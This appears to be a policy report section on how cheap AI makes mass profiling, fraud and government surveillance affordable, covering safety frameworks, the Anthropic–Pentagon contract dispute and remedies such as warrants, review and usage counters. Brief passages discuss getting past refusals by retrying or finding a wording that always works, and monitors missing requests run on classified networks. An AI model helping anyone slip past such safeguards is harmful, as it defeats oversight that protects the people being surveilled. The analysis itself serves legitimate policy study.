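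Anthropic defines catastrophic risks more broadly, as the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The end of democracy in a large country might qualify, but a city police force identifying everyone at a march would not.

### Adding a budget

A simple formula shows how price and ability both contribute to harm:

expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × success rate × harm per success

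attempts per actor = budget ÷ cost per attempt

Suppose a criminal has $10,000 to spend on fraud. Tailoring a scam by hand costs $50 per target and works 2% of the time, so the criminal can make 200 attempts and defraud 4 people. If a model can tailor the scam for 5 cents per target but succeeds only 1% of the time, the criminal can make 200,000 attempts and defraud 2,000 people.

A model that succeeds half as often as a person but makes 1,000 times as many attempts would produce 500 times as many victims. A tester who compared only success rates would miss this increase. At the costs per click in Czybik and colleagues' phishing experiment, $10,000 would buy 400 clicks on messages written by people and about 33,000 on messages written by a model, if the sender has enough addresses.

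The formula's estimate can be too high because the criminal may run out of targets, and because the success rate falls with more attempts, since the best targets usually come first. The estimate can also be too low because the formula assumes a fixed number of actors, while a cheap fraud attracts people who would not have bothered with an expensive one.

The price of a model hardly matters for some harms. Imagine that 100 groups want to make a deadly pathogen and none has the skill. A new model gives each group a one-in-1,000 chance of success, and a success would kill a million people. If each group tries once, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths. Cutting the model's price wouldn't change that figure, because none of the groups is short of money for tokens. For this kind of harm, companies are right to test what their models can do.

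In persuasion, getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Advertising, for example, made up nearly all of the cost of a conversation with Chen and colleagues' chatbot. When reaching people is the main expense, cheaper models don't allow many more attempts, so a model helps mostly by raising the success rate. The report cites an estimate that each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model makes it about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. It therefore makes sense for Google to test how well a model manipulates people, but the same approach would miss most of what a model adds to profiling.

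### When the actor is powerful

The formula changes again when the actor is a government agency instead of a gang. Suppose the agency has $10 million to judge people from records it already holds. It can examine 200,000 people at $50 each, or 200 million, nearly 60% of Americans, at 5 cents each.

| | Criminal gang | Government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10,000 | $10 million |
| People examined at 5 cents each | 200,000 | 200 million |
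| Access to data | Has to steal, buy or search for it | Often holds it lawfully |
| Need to hide | From police, banks and the AI company | Little, if the work is legal |
| What it can do with a result | Trick the person | Audit, arrest or deport the person |
| Effect of a failed attempt | Usually none | Possibly a false accusation |

The last row shows that the formula omits part of the harm, because it includes only successes and an agency can also hurt the people it judges wrongly. Its successes can also be harmful if it aims to find critics.

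The companies' safeguards mostly assume a malicious user who has to get past the company. OpenAI lists three ways to show that such users can't cause severe harm: the model refuses them, monitors catch them, or only trusted people have access. Anthropic lets trusted users bypass some of its filters, and Google lists user verification as a possible measure. A tax agency would pass any reasonable identity check. Its requests would look like ordinary audits, and it might have a contract with the company.

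Google also suggests that a small, private deployment may pose much less risk than a public one. That makes sense for weapons, because fewer strangers can access the model. But the reverse can be true for surveillance, since one private deployment inside an intelligence agency could affect more people than a million public accounts.

Companies can write threat models for powerful actors when they choose to. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers show it won't make even teams backed by leading states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also wants controls on a developer's staff, including the chief executive. No similar rule covers an agency that uses a model lawfully to examine its own citizens.

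### Barak's proposal

In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak proposes that companies track the use of AI to collect, analyse or de-anonymise people's data at mass scale, just as they track its use for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They would also track its use to automate high-stakes decisions, such as whom to prosecute. The piece gives Barak's personal views and followed OpenAI's agreement to supply models to the Department of War.

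Barak considers these risks "no less catastrophic than bioweapons" because they could end a democracy. That comparison is hard to test. A pathogen can kill people under any government, while a takeover would also need cooperative officials, weak courts and a leader who wanted one. But Barak's tax agency example still works as a threat model, because a threat model has to describe how a disaster could happen, not show that one is likely.

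Under the proposal, companies would build tests for these risks and report the results. Because much government work is secret, Barak asks companies to at least be open about their process when they can't publish the findings. Barak is confident that researchers could learn to measure the risks with enough time, but less confident that they will have enough time.

Barak points out that a safeguard against mass surveillance doesn't need to be perfect, because the harm depends on volume. If a safeguard stopped 99 requests in 100, a terrorist who needed one answer could keep asking until a request got through. On the first pass, an agency judging 200 million people would get answers about only 2 million. Repeating the refused requests until they worked would raise its cost from 5 cents to about $5 a person, so the $10 million that would have covered everyone without the safeguard would cover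 only 2 million people.

This works only if the safeguard fails at random. An engineer who found one wording that always got through could use it for everybody. A monitor might notice 200 million similar requests, but not if the model ran on a classified network that the company couldn't see.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* came out nearly three months after Barak's essay and did not add mass surveillance to its categories. Neither did the April version of Google's framework or the July version of Anthropic's.

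### What a cost test would measure

A company that took up the proposal would need metrics to track, the most direct being the cost per correct identification at a fixed precision. Without a fixed precision, a model could look cheap by guessing a name for everyone.

Lermen and colleagues have already done most of this work, reporting both the cost of each attempt and how often their agent was right. All their agent experiments together cost less than $2,000, so a company could afford to repeat them for every major release. Testers can know the right answers without unmasking anyone. They can use people who have published their own names, as in the Hacker News test, or split one person's posts in two and ask the model to match the halves.

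Testers have to fix the precision because it affects the cost of a correct match. In the LinkedIn matching test, raising the precision from 90% to 99% cut the share of correct accounts found from 55–68% to 45%. If each attempt cost the same, a correct match would cost between a fifth and a half more. An older method without language models found 0.1% at 99% precision, so each correct match would cost about 450 times as much even at the same price per attempt.

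A second measure is the number of people covered per dollar. The hypothetical benefits office covered one person for every $200 with a caseworker and two people per dollar with a model. This measure is easy to calculate but doesn't capture accuracy, so a tester would have to report error rates with it.

The third is the number of human hours needed per thousand people. It doesn't depend on token prices, and it shows how many people could notice a mistake or refuse an order. The table applies it to cases from earlier sections, assuming a 2,000-hour working year for the Stasi's staff and leaving out its informants.

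| Method | Human hours per thousand people |
|---|---|
| Following a car with five vehicles for 28 days | 3,360,000 |
| The Stasi's full-time staff, per year | About 11,000 |
| A caseworker reading every benefits file | 4,000 |
| A model, with a caseworker confirming every result | 500 |
| A model, with a caseworker confirming one in ten | 50 |
| The 2025 check of foreign students' names | 0.6 to 1.8 |

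The last row leaves out contractors. The figure there is so low because ordinary software can answer a question as simple as whether a name appears in a police database. A useful test would measure how many hours of work remain for harder questions, such as what a person believes.

Anthropic and Google already include cost in their thresholds for automated research. Anthropic counts a model as able to replace all its researchers only if it can do so at no more than five times their cost. Google similarly requires roughly comparable cost. Both companies recognize that an ability matters less if nobody can afford it, at least when the work is their own.

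A cost test would also have to cover different models. If a model was below OpenAI's "High" level, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a smaller version unless it has reason to expect a significant jump in ability. Google re-examines a later version of a model if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. A model that does the same work for a tenth of the price meets neither condition. This is reasonable for weapons, but for profiling, the cheaper version may matter more than the expensive original.

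### Objections to tracking

The harms are spread across many people, but the frameworks focus on disasters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". If criminals used a model to take $136, the figure Heiding and colleagues assumed for one fraud, from each of 10 million people, the losses would total $1.36 billion but wouldn't arise from a single incident. Adding up small losses would solve this problem for fraud, but not for fear or lost privacy, which have no agreed unit of measurement.

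Much of the activity is also legal. A company that treated a lawful audit as misuse would be substituting its own judgment for the law, and many people would object to a private firm deciding which government programmes are acceptable. But companies already refuse some lawful business. OpenAI, for example, bans the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. Measuring a model's capabilities is also a smaller step than refusing to sell it.

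A better version of the complaint is that legislatures should make these choices. Elected representatives can weigh preventing a terrorist attack against deterring a protest, and they can bind every supplier. A company acting alone would achieve little if the agency could switch to a rival or download an open model. Legislators would still need to know what surveillance costs, though, and agencies have little reason to tell them. A company that published prices and error rates would give them some of that information.

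Publishing this research has its own risk. A result like "identifies two-thirds of pseudonymous users for a few dollars each" is a useful warning to the public, but a secret police force could read it as a reason to adopt the method. Lermen and colleagues responded to this risk by reporting their results but withholding the agent and the exact instructions they gave it.

Companies that want to prevent catastrophes worry most about dilution, because safety teams have limited time and a list that includes every serious social problem might weaken the commitments on pathogens. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get the attention they warrant. Google DeepMind (2025) said it revised its thresholds to single out the threats that need the most rigorous governance. The hypothetical pathogen example, with its 100,000 expected deaths, shows why companies would focus on the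 most severe threats.

Companies can track a risk without giving it their strictest treatment. OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories", including nuclear weapons, for risks that it can't yet measure well or that don't meet its criteria. It develops threat models and tests for these risks without promising to hold back a release. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" for harms that are significant but not severe, so far only for weapons and for models that might undermine human control. Mass analysis and de-anonymisation would fit either arrangement. A company could start by running Lermen and colleagues' tests on each new model, including small ones, and reporting the price of a correct identification.

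## Ways to make mass inference costly again

A price test would show the public how cheap it has become to judge a person, but it wouldn't raise the cost. Lawmakers, engineers and AI suppliers could raise the total cost per person without making models more expensive to run, by making it more expensive to obtain the data, check the result or act on it.

| Remedy | Cost it raises | Whom it slows most | Easiest way round it |
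|---|---|---|---|
| A warrant for each person | Obtaining data | Police | Buying the data |
| Deletion deadlines | Obtaining old data | Anyone searching the past | Keeping a model's notes |
| Storing data on the user's phone | Obtaining data on many people | Police without a suspect | Other apps and phone companies |
| A supplier's refusal | Analysis | Small agencies | A rival supplier or an open model |
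| Human review | Checking | Agencies that judge many people | Approving results unread |
| Paying people examined for nothing | Examining the innocent | Offices that watch their budgets | Examining people in secret |
| AI advice for the accused | Acting | Agencies that profit from silence | Penalties nobody hears about |

### Warrants and deletion

Suppose an officer spends two hours applying for a warrant and a judge spends half an hour reading the application, both at $50 an hour. A warrant covering one person then costs $125, far more than the $20 a typical claimant was worth to the invented benefits office. But the *Chatrie* warrant initially covered 19 people. At the same total cost, that is about $6.60 per person, and a warrant covering 3,000 people would cost about 4 cents per person.

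A warrant rule protects large numbers of people only if judges demand a separate reason for each person. The Supreme Court left this open in *Chatrie* and sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether each step of the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause.

Agencies can avoid warrants by buying records or by running a model on files they already hold. Pending bills would forbid the purchases. A ban on a particular use, such as searching tax files for political critics, would cover both methods, but it would be hard to enforce because outsiders rarely learn why an official opened a file.

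Deletion deadlines prevent an agency from looking back at someone who has only just come under suspicion, because no amount of money can restore deleted records. But a model can reduce a month of location records to one line, such as "attends a mosque on Fridays", and an agency could delete the records and keep the line. A deadline therefore has to cover conclusions as well as records. California's privacy law already treats such conclusions as personal information.

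Rules against combining databases target the step that turns harmless records into a profile, but they can work slowly. For example, the new version of SAVE, the citizenship database, had run for a year before a judge blocked it, and the block lasted only a few months.

### Europe's prohibitions

The most direct approach is to ban certain inferences whatever they cost, as the European Union's AI Act does. Its prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. It also bans building face databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately, and using people's faces or other biometric data to infer their politics, religion or sexual orientation. Police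 may use live face recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person.

The wording of the EU AI Act's bans leaves gaps. A police force that adds one fact about a person's conduct to the profile can argue that it no longer relies "solely" on profiling. The ban on inferring people's politics covers biometric data, so it doesn't apply to a model that reads their posts, which is the kind of inference language models have made cheap. Europe's data protection law separately restricts some of this inference.

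The Act deliberately excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and this is its largest gap. A European AI company that wanted to stop an intelligence agency from using its model for mass surveillance would have to rely on its contract.

### Keeping data on the phone

Google's Location History made geofence warrants possible because it stored the movements of more than 500 million people who had switched it on in one central place. In July 2025 Google moved the records onto users' devices. Google has told the Supreme Court that it can therefore no longer answer geofence warrants for this data.

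After Google's change, police who suspect someone can still get a warrant for that person's phone and may find the person's movements on it. Police who have no suspect would need to seize every phone in the neighbourhood. The change left the cost of examining one chosen person roughly where it was and made examining a crowd impractical, which is what a remedy should do when a harm used to be limited by its cost.

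Users gave up little for this protection. Justice Elena Kagan noted in *Chatrie* that whether a service keeps data on the phone or on a company's servers makes no real difference to users. Police lost more, though they have turned to phone companies' less precise records. Brokers also still sell location data from other apps.

Data minimisation, the practice of collecting only what a service needs, has a similar effect at an earlier stage. A weather app needs its user's town, not a position accurate to 20 metres every two minutes, and a company that never collects such a record can't sell it, leak it or hand it over. End-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, forces an agency that wants to read them to get into one of their phones. Encrypted messaging usually still leaves a record of who wrote to whom and when, and a model can infer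 a good deal from that.

Companies control these designs, so they can undo them. An advertising business loses money by collecting less data, so it will seldom minimise collection unless a law requires it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also refuse to let customers use their models for mass surveillance. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, and the dispute is the best evidence of what a refusal achieves.

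The fullest account of the talks is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

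In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the phrase "any lawful use".

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. His concern about autonomous weapons was reliability, because Claude might make fatal mistakes. On surveillance, Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI had changed what was possible in ways the law was not written to address. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

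The Pentagon replied that the limit was unnecessary. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that this was illegal anyway. The two sides probably meant different things by "mass surveillance", since a contract term against something the Pentagon had no interest in doing would not have constrained it. An agency can lawfully buy the movements and browsing histories of millions of people and have a model study them. Amodei called that surveillance, but an official could sincerely say that the department only did what the law allowed.

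The Pentagon's memo justifying its later action weakens the claim that the law already covered everything. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, complained in the memo that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". He may have been thinking mainly of weapons, since the memo doesn't separate the two limits.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to drop the limits. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were inconsistent, since they implied that Anthropic was both a danger and indispensable. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's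 products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the letter covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts, and announced that Anthropic would sue. That same morning, Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, saying "we are very close here".

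### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, but Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access a model once the military has installed it, or see what officials ask it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

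The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to stop it doing authorised work, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Katsas also worried that heavily restricted models might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the law as aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product, and its history as concerned with hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

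Katsas's fear is better founded than the claim about remote control. A company can't control an installed model remotely, but it does train the next one and could train it to refuse certain work. Boaz Barak hopes such refusals will be a safeguard against an automated tax agency that targets the president's critics. Military commanders see the same ability to refuse as a possible failure in the field, so a model would have to distinguish between the two situations.

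Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings since 2018 that favoured the president's side. The case was still open in November. For now, Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, while the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems.

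### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. By OpenAI's account, the deal allowed lawful use but ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Critics doubted that the original wording ruled it out. In early March, the company added a clause under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using purchased data. Military intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a further contract change to use the models.

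The added clause addresses Amodei's main worry, since it mentions purchased data. The word "intentionally" weakens it, because a search for foreign agents can cover a great many Americans without anyone intending it. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", and he later apologised for its tone.

In May 2026 the Pentagon made deals with eight technology companies, which gave it plenty of alternatives to Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials also described early use of leading models tuned for the military. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic, and expected the rest to move that month.

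So the refusal delayed the Pentagon by roughly half a year, at least for work that other models could do. Much of the expense fell on Anthropic, which says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Other suppliers will consider that before they insist on a limit.

Government policy has since made limits harder to enforce. Trump's June 2026 memo on AI in national security forbids suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying, without government approval, a model that the armed forces depend on. The privacy group EPIC calls the memo's promise to respect civil liberties "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The detailed policy, which might have made the promise more concrete, was due in September.

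### Should a company have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued more carefully that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president.

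The strength of this objection depends on what Anthropic asked for. Michael testified that in December 2025 its leaders said officials would have to call the company for permission to make an exception during an operation. If so, that would have put an executive in the chain of command, and the Pentagon was right to refuse. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its two usage limits, and Amodei denied wanting one.

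A published limit on a whole category of use is much more ordinary. The buyer knows about it beforehand and can buy from another company, as the Pentagon did. If the Pentagon can buy from eight other companies, no single company can block that use by refusing.

But that answer also shows why contract terms are a poor substitute for law. They work as public policy only if every capable supplier adopts them, and Thayer's objection would apply in full to a group of firms that jointly decided what a government may do. Amodei seems to accept part of this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he writes that neither governments nor companies can safely control AI alone. A statute against bulk analysis of Americans' data would bind all the suppliers and their customers, and voters could hold someone responsible for it.

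### Open models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would make it less effective for leading AI companies to refuse to support mass inference, even if they all did so. Dwarkesh Patel argues that refusals can only delay it, because a freely available model will soon match the ones that companies now sell. His cost estimate for watching the country's cameras already assumed an open model. Open models can already do simple tasks such as describing a street or reading a benefits file, so refusals would not delay those.

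A supplier's refusal matters more for work that only the best models can do, and for customers who can't run a model themselves. Suppose setting up an open model on private computers costs $500,000. That is $50 a file for a town with 10,000 files, which would rule out examining most people, but less than a fifth of a cent a file for a national agency with files on 330 million people. Because a refusal mostly raises the fixed cost, it can stop a county sheriff much more easily than the NSA.

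A downloaded model also has nobody watching it. Its maker can write conditions into the licence, but won't see what the agency asks.

### Counting people instead of reading requests

Barak points out that mass surveillance needs volume, so another possible safeguard is for suppliers to track how many audits each customer runs. A supplier that sees a customer has run 200 million audits doesn't need to judge whether each one is fair.

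Anthropic could not have done this for the Pentagon, because it had no access to the risk scores that the military version of Claude recorded for each request. Anthropic couldn't have learned much from the bill either. Judging 200 million people at 5 cents each costs $10 million, only a twentieth of what the Pentagon could spend under the 2025 agreement.

An independent counter could work better. Software that the agency can't alter would record how many different people's files the models open and report the total, without names, to a court or an inspector. It would have to count people rather than requests, because one request could cover 1,000 people. A judge who authorised a search for 20 suspects would notice a total of 2 million. The agency could run open models outside the counter, so the rule would have to apply to the agency and its files, whatever model it used.

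### Making false accusations expensive

Most of the remedies so far try to stop an agency from examining people. Others raise the cost of checking inferences and acting on them, which depends much less on model prices.

Requiring a person to review every result for half an hour was enough to return the benefits office to 1% coverage. The office could evade this rule by having caseworkers approve each result after a minute. The total cost per claimant would then be about $1.33, and the office would go back to examining 910,000 people. An inspector could catch this by inserting cases known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers approve.

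Requiring the office to pay people it examines who turn out to owe nothing would add a cost that its calculation leaves out. Suppose the payment were $20. In the largest group, 49 claimants in 50 owe nothing, so each examination would cost an average of $20.10 ($19.60 in payments and 50 cents for the model) and bring in $20. The office would go back to its old list of 10,000, where it would spend $105,000 and still recover $5 million. The rule would add little to the cost of investigations that start with good reason for suspicion.

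People who received the payment would also learn that somebody had examined them. An agency that works in secret would resist that, sometimes with good reason. The payment would not deter an official with a political motive, because examining 10,000 critics would cost at most $200,000 in payments, and less if many of them had broken some minor rule.

Amodei's June 2026 proposals include closing the loophole that lets agencies buy data in bulk. They also include a new right for anyone facing a penalty or legal action from the government to have access to AI at least as capable as whatever the government may use against them. Courts or Congress could base this right on the right to a lawyer or on the rules that govern federal agencies.

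The benefits office's letters show what the right might do. Because half of the wrongly accused claimants didn't reply, the office took $36 million it wasn't owed. If AI advice raised their reply rate to 95%, that would fall to $3.6 million. Checking the extra replies would raise the office's costs from $900,000 to about $1.7 million. At 50 cents a person, advice for all 90,000 people who got a letter would cost $45,000.

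The right is weaker in other cases. A citizen with an equally good model still doesn't have equally good files, and the agency decides which records to release. The right can't help people who don't know that an official has put them on a list, or people who did break the minor rule the government singled them out for. The government would also have to reveal how capable its models are, which intelligence agencies would fight. Still, unlike most of the other remedies, the right gets stronger as AI gets cheaper.

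### The case against friction

The robbery that led to *Chatrie* is a good argument against making data harder to get. Police had interviewed witnesses and watched the security footage but had no suspect until Google supplied its list. If the robbery had happened after July 2025, Google could not have supplied the list.

Nobody knows how often these warrants worked, but they could be worth the money to police even if they rarely did. Suppose one in 20 of the 11,554 that Google received in 2020 identified a criminal. At $125 each, that is about $2,500 per solved crime, which is cheap for a robbery or a murder. At 19 people per warrant, police would also have seen the movements of about 380 people for each crime they solved. Someone who lives near a clinic or a mosque may weigh that tradeoff differently from someone whose shop has been robbed.

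Friction can also block services that people want. The office could use its model to find claimants whom it has underpaid, but deletion deadlines or bans on linking databases would hinder that search as much as a search for debts. A tax on AI models would be worse, because an extra $10 a file might stop a tenant or a small newspaper, while an intelligence agency would pay it. Rules that apply only when an agency wants to penalise somebody avoid most of this problem, and searches meant to give people money could be exempt from the $20 payment.

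The hardest objection is that governments without such rules will gain an advantage. Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI for this reason, and proposes that they form a coalition whose members renounce AI-powered repression. Rivals outside the coalition would not be bound by that promise. Limits on domestic surveillance needn't affect satellites, foreign intelligence or weapons, and Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used against foreign targets. But the limits would hinder the search for a foreign agent living under an ordinary name, because investigators have no suspect to name in a warrant.

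The NSA's abandoned call-records programme suggests that such a search can yield very little, though one that covered messages might find more.
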